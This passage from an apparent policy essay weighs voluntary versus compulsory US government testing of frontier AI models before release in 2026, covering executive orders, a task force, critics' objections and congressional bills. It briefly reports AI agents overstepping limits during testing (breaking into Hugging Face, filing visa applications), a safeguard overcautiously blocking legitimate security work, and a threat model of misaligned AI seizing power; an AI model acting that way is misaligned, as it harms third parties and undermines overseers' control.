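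None of this proves that officials have threatened anyone for refusing, though such a threat would be hard to discover. CBS News reported on September 10 that companies had no duty to disclose whether they took part or what the tests found. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company submitted Astra, its first model to reach OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk. If another company had declined to submit a model, the public might never have learned of it. Anthropic reportedly decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, which has no such powers over companies, and this may be a sign that those powers make a difference.

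The binding American rules on frontier AI come from the states. Tam lists a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. As Tam describes them, these laws require disclosure, reporting or audits, but not testing by a state agency before release. Several bills in Congress would require testing, but none has become law.

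### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The framework's review begins about a month before trusted partners receive a model, so it can miss what happens while the developer is still building and testing it. In one of the summer's incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. According to Axios, the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

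On September 29 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It relies on companies' own controls and outside auditors, whereas the June order relies on government tests.

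On October 4, Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, first reported that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI.

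The first meeting did not change the rules on review. According to the White House, the members did not discuss new laws or regulations. They agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and on "model control and accountability". Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

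Reporting is the part most likely to become compulsory. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter proposes examining whether to require AI laboratories by law to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Clayton defended the idea after news emerged that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes him as saying that a company is responsible if its product does such things, though he also wanted to avoid holding developers back. Under a duty to report, the government would learn about dangerous behaviour during development, but companies would not have to wait for permission before release.

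Kupor went further on testing in an interview on October 12, which MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarises. He said that developers must vet their products before release and that the government would not simply wait for them to report that they had done so. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards, and that officials could check compliance and take enforcement action. He did not propose requiring companies to get approval before release, and he warned that slowing American development would not stop adversaries from advancing theirs.

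Some Democrats doubt that a task force can do the job. Representative Lori Trahan objected that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which will soon put them in a better position to supply one. The new Congress will already be in session when the task force's 120 days run out.

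## The case that review slows civilian AI and helps rivals

President Trump made this argument briefly on May 21, when he called off the signing of his draft order. He said that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar and still advised him, had called that morning. Sacks told him that companies were already cooperating, and that federal review before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China, according to Politico's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*.

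The draft order that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg objected to was mild. Press reports differed on whether it made review compulsory, but *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a leaked copy with the same clause against mandatory licensing that appears in the final order. The industry was also divided. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that the three men lobbied against the draft, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support for it.

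Spelled out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. Government review adds time before a model's release.
2. AI advances so fast that a delay of a few weeks costs users and developers a great deal.
3. Developers outside the review, mainly Chinese and open-weight ones, release their models without waiting.
4. Users who can't get the best American model switch to one of theirs.
5. The reviewed companies lose customers and revenue, and have less to spend on the next model.
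6. The review adds too little security to justify these losses.

Most of this case is empirical. Researchers can use release dates, revenue and usage figures to check whether reviews delay releases and whether customers leave. Whether rivals must wait too depends partly on which models the law covers. Whether the security justifies any delay and lost customers is partly a question of values.

### Time before release

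In a statement reproduced in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, worries that the June order gives officials no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or which partners may have it. He has also noted that developers recently released six models in three months. At that pace, if every model were reviewed, a 90-day review would put six models under examination at once, and a 30-day review would put two. A small agency could easily develop a backlog.

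Officials may also have an incentive to be slow. Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* draws a comparison with the FDA, citing a 2007 article by Henry Miller and David Henderson of the Hoover Institution. They argued that regulators who don't know a technology tend to fear it and demand unnecessary tests to protect themselves. The public blames an official who approves a harmful product, but rarely notices the harm done by delaying a good one. Sacks and other White House advisers have warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment whoever oversees it, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Moving the review from the NSA to CAISI would therefore not satisfy them.

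However, Sacks did not think the June order itself would delay anything. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits him with getting the review cut to 30 days. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that he then wrote that this change let companies take part "without delaying new model releases". He also understood the order to cover only models that bring a step change in cyber abilities, such as Mythos, and not routine updates. If he was right, a short and narrow review doesn't cause delay or the other losses that would follow from it.

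Three weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Sacks responded that the country would depart from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He had accepted the order's text, so he was objecting to how officials acted afterward.

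### What a lost month costs

Sacks said on June 8 that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). By that estimate, a 30-day delay would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, makes the commercial case against delay. In an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, he says that developers recover much of the enormous cost of training a frontier model in the few months after its release. Then competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay cuts into the most profitable period. Ball's reasoning doesn't depend on who employs him, but he has an interest in the matter, since OpenAI had just hired him as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*.

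The loss that Ball describes is greatest when some developers have to wait for review and others don't. Suppose a model would normally have six months before a competitor releases a better one. If review delays only the first model by a month, its developer loses a sixth of that time. The developer still gets the full six months if review delays both models equally.

Users lose the benefits of a better model while they wait for it. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argues that European regulation has already delayed product launches and left European consumers behind. A model may also be less capable when it returns. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) notes that Anthropic's Fable returned after several weeks with safeguards that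 limited its abilities and more often handed requests to weaker models.

If every American model comes out a month late, the lead in public models stays a month shorter than it would otherwise be. That loss grows only if the delay also slows work on later models, most likely through lost revenue.

### Rivals that do not wait

Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, estimated that Chinese models were roughly nine months behind and predicted that they would start closing the gap immediately if every American frontier release had to be slow and staggered. Zvi quotes him in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*.

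Chinese developers have an advantage under current American rules because the review is voluntary and leaves out open models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 in July and published its weights 11 days later without having to pass an American review. But Congress could change this. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring any sufficiently capable model, including a Chinese open-weight one, to pass the same safety tests before being sold in the United States. Chinese developers could then no longer win American customers by skipping the review. The EU's AI Act already applies to providers wherever they are based.

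The claim that rivals don't wait fails in any market where the law also covers their models, but it could still hold elsewhere. An American law would not stop a company in Brazil from adopting a Chinese model while a competing American model was under review in Washington. Even in the United States, officials would struggle to keep people from downloading open weights available abroad.

Chinese developers also face a review at home. According to Lawfare, every AI service offered to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before deployment, and developers had registered more than 700 generative models by the end of 2025. This review is largely about political content, and it may not take as long as an American one would.

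Blaze Media mostly accepts the argument about China, but it also suggests that if Chinese developers make progress by copying American models, slower American releases would slow them down too. Distillation, for example, means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it requires access to the stronger model.

### Lost customers and lost revenue

Delay helps a rival only if customers switch. Axios reported in June that use of Chinese open models had surged on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models. But it attributed the surge to customers trying to save money, so the surge isn't evidence that delayed American releases made them switch.

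A better example comes from Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Just Security reports that its staff first tried to investigate the attack with a closed American model, whose safeguards misclassified their requests as hacking and blocked them. They then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. An overcautious safeguard caused the switch, not a late release, but the case shows how easily a customer can replace a restricted American model with a Chinese one. Many American companies want to keep that option. When officials considered restricting Chinese models, 179 AI companies signed a letter opposing the idea, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them.

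If enough customers left, developers would find it harder to pay for new models and data centres. Ball argues that the companies building data centres expect to sell to nearly the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred firms chosen by the government. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish" for investors. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned that the restrictions could crash the American AI market. All three made these predictions in the first days after the government restricted GPT-5.6, before anyone could know the effect on sales.

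Curran doubted that the government would allow this. He thought it would restrict Chinese models in some way, and perhaps ban them, because otherwise users would leave the American companies for equally good open models. Officials began discussing restrictions after Kimi K3 came out. Restrictions would reduce what Chinese developers gain from American delays, but American users would have to wait for domestic models without being able to use foreign ones.

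### The value of the security gained

Lyons doubts that a government can certify a model as safe. He argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties, so its risks are limited and measurable, while a language model can behave differently across a nearly infinite range of requests. Developers with full access to their own models can't eliminate false answers, so an official certificate would give the public a "false sense of security". This is a good argument against FDA-style licensing, but it is weaker against CAISI and UK AISI, which don't certify models. They can report a dangerous fault without claiming to have found all the others.

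Ball called the benefit of the June order "barely articulable" and asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent is at least a partial answer, since CAISI found a flaw that OpenAI then fixed. But CAISI found it under its own voluntary agreement, so the example doesn't show what the new process would add.

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), another think tank sceptical of regulation, says in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that models seem to get better at finding software flaws gradually rather than in sudden jumps. If so, each release adds only a little danger, and examining each one separately would achieve little. But small gains add up, and someone has to notice when a model becomes able to do serious harm. Even Sacks, who saw "very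 little evidence" for predictions of imminent catastrophe, described Mythos as being at the level of a cyber weapon.

Lyons takes Mythos as proof that companies can manage such dangers themselves, since no law required Anthropic to hold the model back. He expects reputation and lawsuits to push other developers to do the same, and industry standards to emerge from individual cases. That would avoid delaying every model, but lawsuits come after the damage, and other companies may not hold back as Anthropic did.

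Measurement can narrow this disagreement without ending it. Two people could agree that a review takes a month and finds one serious flaw in every ten models, and still disagree about whether finding those flaws justifies the delay.

### Early access for a chosen few

Some critics object to the public having to wait for a model that government agencies and selected companies can already use. Their objection applies whether or not China gains from the delay. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that about 20 organisations with White House approval got GPT-5.6 Sol first. The government did not publish the list, and there was no way to apply. OpenAI went along with this but said it should not become the "long-term default".

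The companies on such a list can improve their products and defences before their competitors can. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who support the review on balance, accept that it lets officials favour some companies over others, and that companies left out may be less prepared for new attacks. Stout thinks security comes from spreading useful AI widely instead of concentrating it in a few approved organisations.

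However, Anthropic had already staged the release of Mythos, choosing its own partners, before officials gained a say in the choice. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* notes that officials had vetoed some of Anthropic's plans to give more organisations access.

### The burden on small firms

Review also has fixed costs, such as preparing documents, answering officials' questions and keeping an expensive model idle. Lyons argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb these much more easily than a start-up, which might never enter the market. Companies would also have to make their products more alike to meet the same requirements, leaving them fewer ways to compete. He recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons accepts that Altman's concern for safety is sincere, but points out that established companies have often welcomed regulation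 because it keeps out competitors.

Anthropic and OpenAI's support for the May draft fits this account. Musk and Zuckerberg's opposition fits it less well, because their companies could easily afford a review.

The strength of the objection depends on how many models the rules cover. Licensing every AI product would burden small firms heavily. A review of a few frontier models would rarely apply to them directly, because training such a model costs so much that few small firms attempt it. It would affect them mainly as customers, if a larger competitor got early access to a model and they did not. A start-up about to reach the frontier for the first time would have the most to fear, because it would have a single important product and no experience of dealing with security agencies.

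### From voluntary review to licensing

Many critics worry more about what could follow than about the 30 days. Stout says a review that rests on classified tests and federal decisions can "grow teeth later", and that a future administration could use it to pressure companies over lawful content or draw them into surveillance. He cites two precedents from the 1990s, the export controls on encryption and the Clipper Chip, a government proposal for encryption devices that officials could unlock. Ball also thought the order was building the infrastructure for licensing.

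In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, published by the James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) uses China as an example of registration turning into licensing. Beijing first required platforms to register their algorithms, and added security assessments for generative AI in 2023. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its political line. Loesel supports voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release, but he objects to letting officials withhold permission, because they could demand concessions from a company that can't earn anything until they agree.

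In America, review could become licensing through legislation. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. A House bill introduced on November 10 would make NSA review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review could last 30 days and be extended by another 30, and companies would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. They could release the model if the government missed its deadline, so the review could not delay it indefinitely. Neither proposal has become law, but both show that the critics' fear is realistic. Supporters of compulsory testing would welcome this change. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern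 Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the voluntary order as scaffolding for a mandatory system.

Review could also become compulsory in practice without any new law. Londoño argues that this has already happened, and calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". Now that the Commerce Department has restricted Fable and Mythos, he expects companies that refuse testing to face retaliation. He thinks this arrangement may be worse than an FDA for AI, because the FDA has established procedures, must give technical reasons, and answers to Congress. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The complaint also comes from the left, where the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called the scheme "voluntary" in name only.

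The restriction on Fable is weaker evidence of retaliation than Londoño suggests. By his own account, Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The department restricted a company that claimed to have cooperated, which shows that testing did not protect the company, but not that officials punish companies that refuse to cooperate. The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 also came in June, before the agencies had completed the framework, so they show how officials acted without settled rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that rejecting a formal process would lead to this kind of improvised control.

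### Better models inside the company than outside

A review before release doesn't stop a developer from training its next model or using the finished one internally. A longer wait for the public therefore widens the gap between the best model inside the company and the best one available outside it. *Model access for third parties* argues that earlier delays created only a small gap because successive models were similar. When models improve faster, the same delay creates a larger gap.

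AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* makes this objection on safety grounds. It warns that a review meant to make AI safer could increase the greatest danger, which is that a misaligned AI, or a small group controlling a powerful one, could seize power from inside a company while everyone else has only weaker models.

If developers keep training and using new models during a review, the review delays public access without reducing America's technical lead over China. Critics who argue that review harms both the public and that lead therefore have to show that lost revenue or restrictions on internal use would also slow development.

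AI Futures Notes recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows its development and internal use. The government could follow this recommendation by dropping the review, but it could also keep the review and start it before the company's own staff begin to use the model.

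## The case for compulsory government testing before release

Supporters of compulsory testing want a law requiring developers to let a government body examine their most capable models before release. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote the main House bill with Mike Lawler, a Republican. Gottheimer says it would let the country "safely deploy AI, and win the race the right way", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Like the critics, he wants to stay ahead of China, but he disagrees that review would hinder this.

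Some Democrats argue that the lack of a law helps Chinese developers. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes an August letter in which five senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". A customer who fears that an American model may suddenly disappear has a reason to adopt a Chinese one. The senators wanted Congress to write the process into law. This argument supports fixed rules, but a voluntary scheme could also have those, so supporters of compulsory review need other reasons for it.

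### Harms that nobody can pay for afterwards

Most products reach the market without a government's permission. People injured by a product can sue, and the fear of lawsuits makes companies more careful. An essay published by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that this arrangement fails for the worst harms AI could do. Insurers and compensation funds can pay the victims of a chemical plant explosion, but nobody could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. The essay also points out that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so beyond a certain point further damage costs them nothing. It concludes that the law has to prevent such harms beforehand, through licensing, independent testing and a power to halt dangerous work.

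The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies once they are released. A compulsory law would therefore have to cover these models, which the administration's framework does not. A bill from Senator Mark Warner, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at seriously dangerous tasks. The words "could be modified" matter most for open models, since anyone can train them further.

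Irreversibility makes it valuable to stop a dangerous model in time, but a test might not identify the model as dangerous. The argument for compulsory testing therefore also depends on how much the tests find.

### Why a developer may test too little

Suppose one more month of testing would cost a developer $300 million in lost sales, and there is a one in 200 chance that the extra testing would reveal a flaw that would otherwise cause $100 billion of damage. The expected benefit to society is $500 million, so the extra month is worthwhile. But if lawsuits and a damaged reputation would cost the company only $20 billion, its own expected benefit is $100 million, and it would do better to release the model without the extra month. These figures are invented, but economists have a name for the other $80 billion of damage. They call it an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part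 in the decision.

A company that tests for an extra month on its own gives up part of the profitable period that Dean Ball described, but it wouldn't fall behind if its competitors had to wait too. Ball's case against delay is therefore also an argument for compulsory review, at least among companies the law can reach.

According to the Common Dreams essay, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it under contracts that the company can't cancel. That averages roughly $140 million a day. A company with bills of that size will find it hard to keep a finished model off the market, even if its own safety researchers want more time. The essay proposes that Congress require frontier developers to hold a federal licence before they can offer shares to the public.

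Companies sometimes hold back models without being forced to, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Warner responded that he was "not sure every AI company would have been this responsible", as quoted in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. A compulsory law is aimed at the least careful company, so a more careful company's restraint doesn't settle whether the law is needed.

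### What the government knows and what a company can refuse

Asad Ramzanali, an AI policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, told a Senate hearing in July that testing before deployment is the government's role because the government employs biologists and nuclear-weapons experts. He also says in EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* that no other field relies on paperwork alone for safety and security concerns this large. Gottheimer said in November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, MeriTalk reports.

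This is a reason for government experts to test models, but not for the law to force companies to let them, since CAISI already brings in such experts under voluntary agreements. Compulsion makes a difference when a company refuses, as Anthropic reportedly did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government and for compulsory, independent audits.

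A company may also fail to notice a problem it would have been willing to report. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a letter from ten House members of both parties, who pointed out that OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. They concluded that Congress could not rely on companies to test their own models and choose which incidents to make public.

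However, that attack happened during testing, so a review just before release would have come too late. The coalition addresses this in its letter by asking for examination before both internal and external deployment.

### The American AI Security Act and its deadline

Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to write the rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about the model's training, the developer's own safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would check before the first release and again before the developer deployed a substantially modified version.

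To address the concern that a small agency would become a bottleneck, the bill lets developers deploy a model if the NSA does not finish reviewing it within 30 days, or 60 with an extension. Suppose developers submit two models a month and the NSA can review only one. If every model needed approval, the queue would grow by one model a month, reaching 12 after a year. Under the bill, the NSA could delay a model by at most 60 days, but about half of the models would be released without a completed review. The staff shortage would then expose the public to unreviewed models instead of leaving developers in a growing queue.

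Allowing a model's release when officials don't act also weakens the incentive to stall that critics see at the FDA, because officials can't avoid blame by putting off the decision.

American law already uses similar deadlines. Companies planning a large merger notify the antitrust authorities and can usually go ahead after 30 days unless the authorities ask for more information or sue. The FDA has 30 days to object before a company begins testing a new drug on people. Selling the drug requires the FDA's approval, which is a much stricter rule.

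The deadline, however, applies only to the review. Before deployment, the developer would generally also have to complete any work that the NSA may recommend at the end of it. If the NSA asks on day 60 for a new safeguard that takes two months to build, the model comes out after four months. An official short of time could also recommend broad restrictions as a precaution. A developer could gain by answering questions slowly, unless the rules pause the deadline while the NSA waits for a reply.

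The effectiveness of a testing requirement depends on the penalty for ignoring it. Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, and would fine companies that don't comply at least $100,000 a day while the model remains available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). An earlier bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley would have the Energy Department do the testing and set fines of at least $1 million a day (LegiSletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025)). Even the higher minimum is less than 1 percent of what Anthropic has reportedly committed to spend on computing each day, so a company might choose to pay the fines unless they were set much higher than the minimum.

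Warner's bill would require developers to give the government their models' weights. Testers could then retrain a model and examine it without the developer watching, but the government would have to protect a second copy of the weights from theft.

### Who could stop a model

The other main proposals give the government a power to intervene, rather than making every model wait for a fixed period. They differ on who may use that power and how much the government has to prove to use it.

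In September three senators were negotiating a bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge a decision in federal court. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). A vague standard would give officials wide discretion and companies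 little idea of how much testing is enough.

Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. But the senators disagreed about who should run the tests, according to Stan, and had published no text by mid-September. These details come from aides and lobbyists describing a draft that was still changing.

Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder for the government to act. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* summarises Politico's report. The government could block a model's release or continued operation only if the model posed an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent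 evaluators under the Commerce Department would assess whether a model posed such a risk. Only that department could bring a case, and only federal judges in the District of Columbia could halt the model.

The thresholds resemble the definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law, but that definition determines what companies must plan for and disclose, while the thresholds in Anthropic's draft limit when the government can intervene. Nobody has been harmed before a release, so the evidence would consist mainly of test results. A model that takes over a simulated network in three attempts out of ten is worrying, but a judge might well not accept this as proof of an imminent billion-dollar attack. The draft would protect companies against hasty decisions based on thin evidence, but that protection might also make it very hard to stop a model in time.

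Anthropic has an interest in such protection because the Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June without going to court. Truthout also notes that AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries, which would give the evaluators a reason to please the companies. Anthropic says the draft reflects policies it has advocated openly since June.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on private auditors. A new Commerce Department official would license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that if the commerce secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", an emergency order could suspend a model's development, deployment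 or internal use. The power over internal use would let officials act in a case such as the Hugging Face attack.

| Proposal | Who assesses the model? | Who can block it? | What if the government does nothing? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | The NSA in effect, through its recommendations | Deployment after the deadline | MeriTalk |
| Senate draft | Disputed; government auditors could test products | The government, with a challenge in court | Release goes ahead | CNA; Reuters; Stan |
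| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Release goes ahead | Truthout |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | Release goes ahead | WLRN; Crowell & Moring |

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of AI models. The agency would have emergency powers designed for AI, so officials could choose a remedy in proportion to the problem instead of having to rely on export controls, which may not apply when a foreigner uses a model running on American servers. Rasser also wants allies to accept one another's tests, which could spare developers from repeating the same review in several countries.

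Critics would expect the companies to gain influence over such an agency, or politicians to misuse it. Rasser replies that the existing system is already open to both. In his account, the June restrictions followed about a day of scrambling, after one company's researchers reported a weakness in another company's models. An agency with its own staff could at least check such a claim before acting on it. But its independence would depend on Congress maintaining adequate funding and safeguards against industry influence.

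A bill from the previous Congress, published by GovInfo, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power.

### Medicines, aircraft and products that change weekly

Supporters often compare AI with industries that already need a licence. The Common Dreams essay says that licensing made the pharmaceutical, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them, and that Congress required federal licences when it opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. The nuclear example is less reassuring than the essay suggests, because American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades after the late 1970s, though high costs and weak demand contributed as well as regulation.

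Three features of these systems carry over to AI: the seller does not make the final decision on safety, products are tested before the public is exposed to them, and the authorities can withdraw a product if a fault appears later. The regulator also need not do every test itself. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf.

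The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a developer's own employees for safety information. Boeing later admitted that two employees had deceived the regulator about new flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. The case supports testing by people the developer doesn't employ, and caution about evaluators paid by the companies they assess.

The comparison with drug approval works less well where approval assumes a fixed product. A pill keeps the same ingredients after approval, but an AI company can change its model's instructions, tools or filters in any week. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in about ten months, and a frontier developer would often have replaced its model by then.

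The American AI Security Act requires a new review after a "substantial modification", so its effect depends heavily on what counts as substantial. If every weekly update counted, the NSA would have at least four reviews of the same product under way at once. If almost nothing counted, a developer could submit a model with few tools and add the risky ones after the review.

A manufacturer of medical devices that use AI can submit a plan to the FDA that describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A frontier developer could similarly get advance permission to adjust its filters, while a new round of training or access to new tools would require another review.

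Such a plan works only if the developer can predict what a change will do, which is harder for a general-purpose model than for software that reads X-rays. A model can also become more dangerous after release even if its developer doesn't change it. Medicine has a milder version of this problem, since some side effects appear only after millions of people have taken a drug. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval, and a law requiring AI testing before release would need to require continued testing too.

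### Whether review restrains speech

American courts presume that any law forbidding people to publish without official permission, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. If releasing a model is a form of speech, compulsory review could face the same presumption.

The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because the government required a licence to export an encryption program he had written, which kept him from publishing it freely online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that his source code was speech and that officials had too much discretion over licences. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the constitution protects source code.

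Supporters of review can reply that courts still allow the government to regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted the program's function. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network also concerns function. A model's weights are also less like speech than source code is, because they are billions of numbers produced by training that nobody can read as text, whereas programmers write and read source code.

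This reply is weaker for biological and chemical weapons, where the danger may lie in written instructions. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but that ruling does not bind other courts.

If models do count as speech, the procedure matters a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films, holding that a censor must quickly either allow a film or go to court and prove that it is unprotected. Anthropic's draft comes closest to this, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge. The American AI Security Act has a short deadline, but leaves the developer to follow the NSA's recommendations or find a way to contest them. Under the Senate draft, the company would also have to start the court case.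 Classified tests would make any such case harder to argue, since a company can't easily challenge evidence it isn't allowed to see.

### Prospects in the new Congress

The Senate talks stalled before the election. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before then. Other senators already had their own AI bills. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on theirs, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Warner had introduced another with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

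The American AI Security Act went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence. Like any bill that hasn't passed, it expires when the new Congress convenes in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Gottheimer has said Congress could begin with national security and critical infrastructure, where he thinks agreement is most likely.

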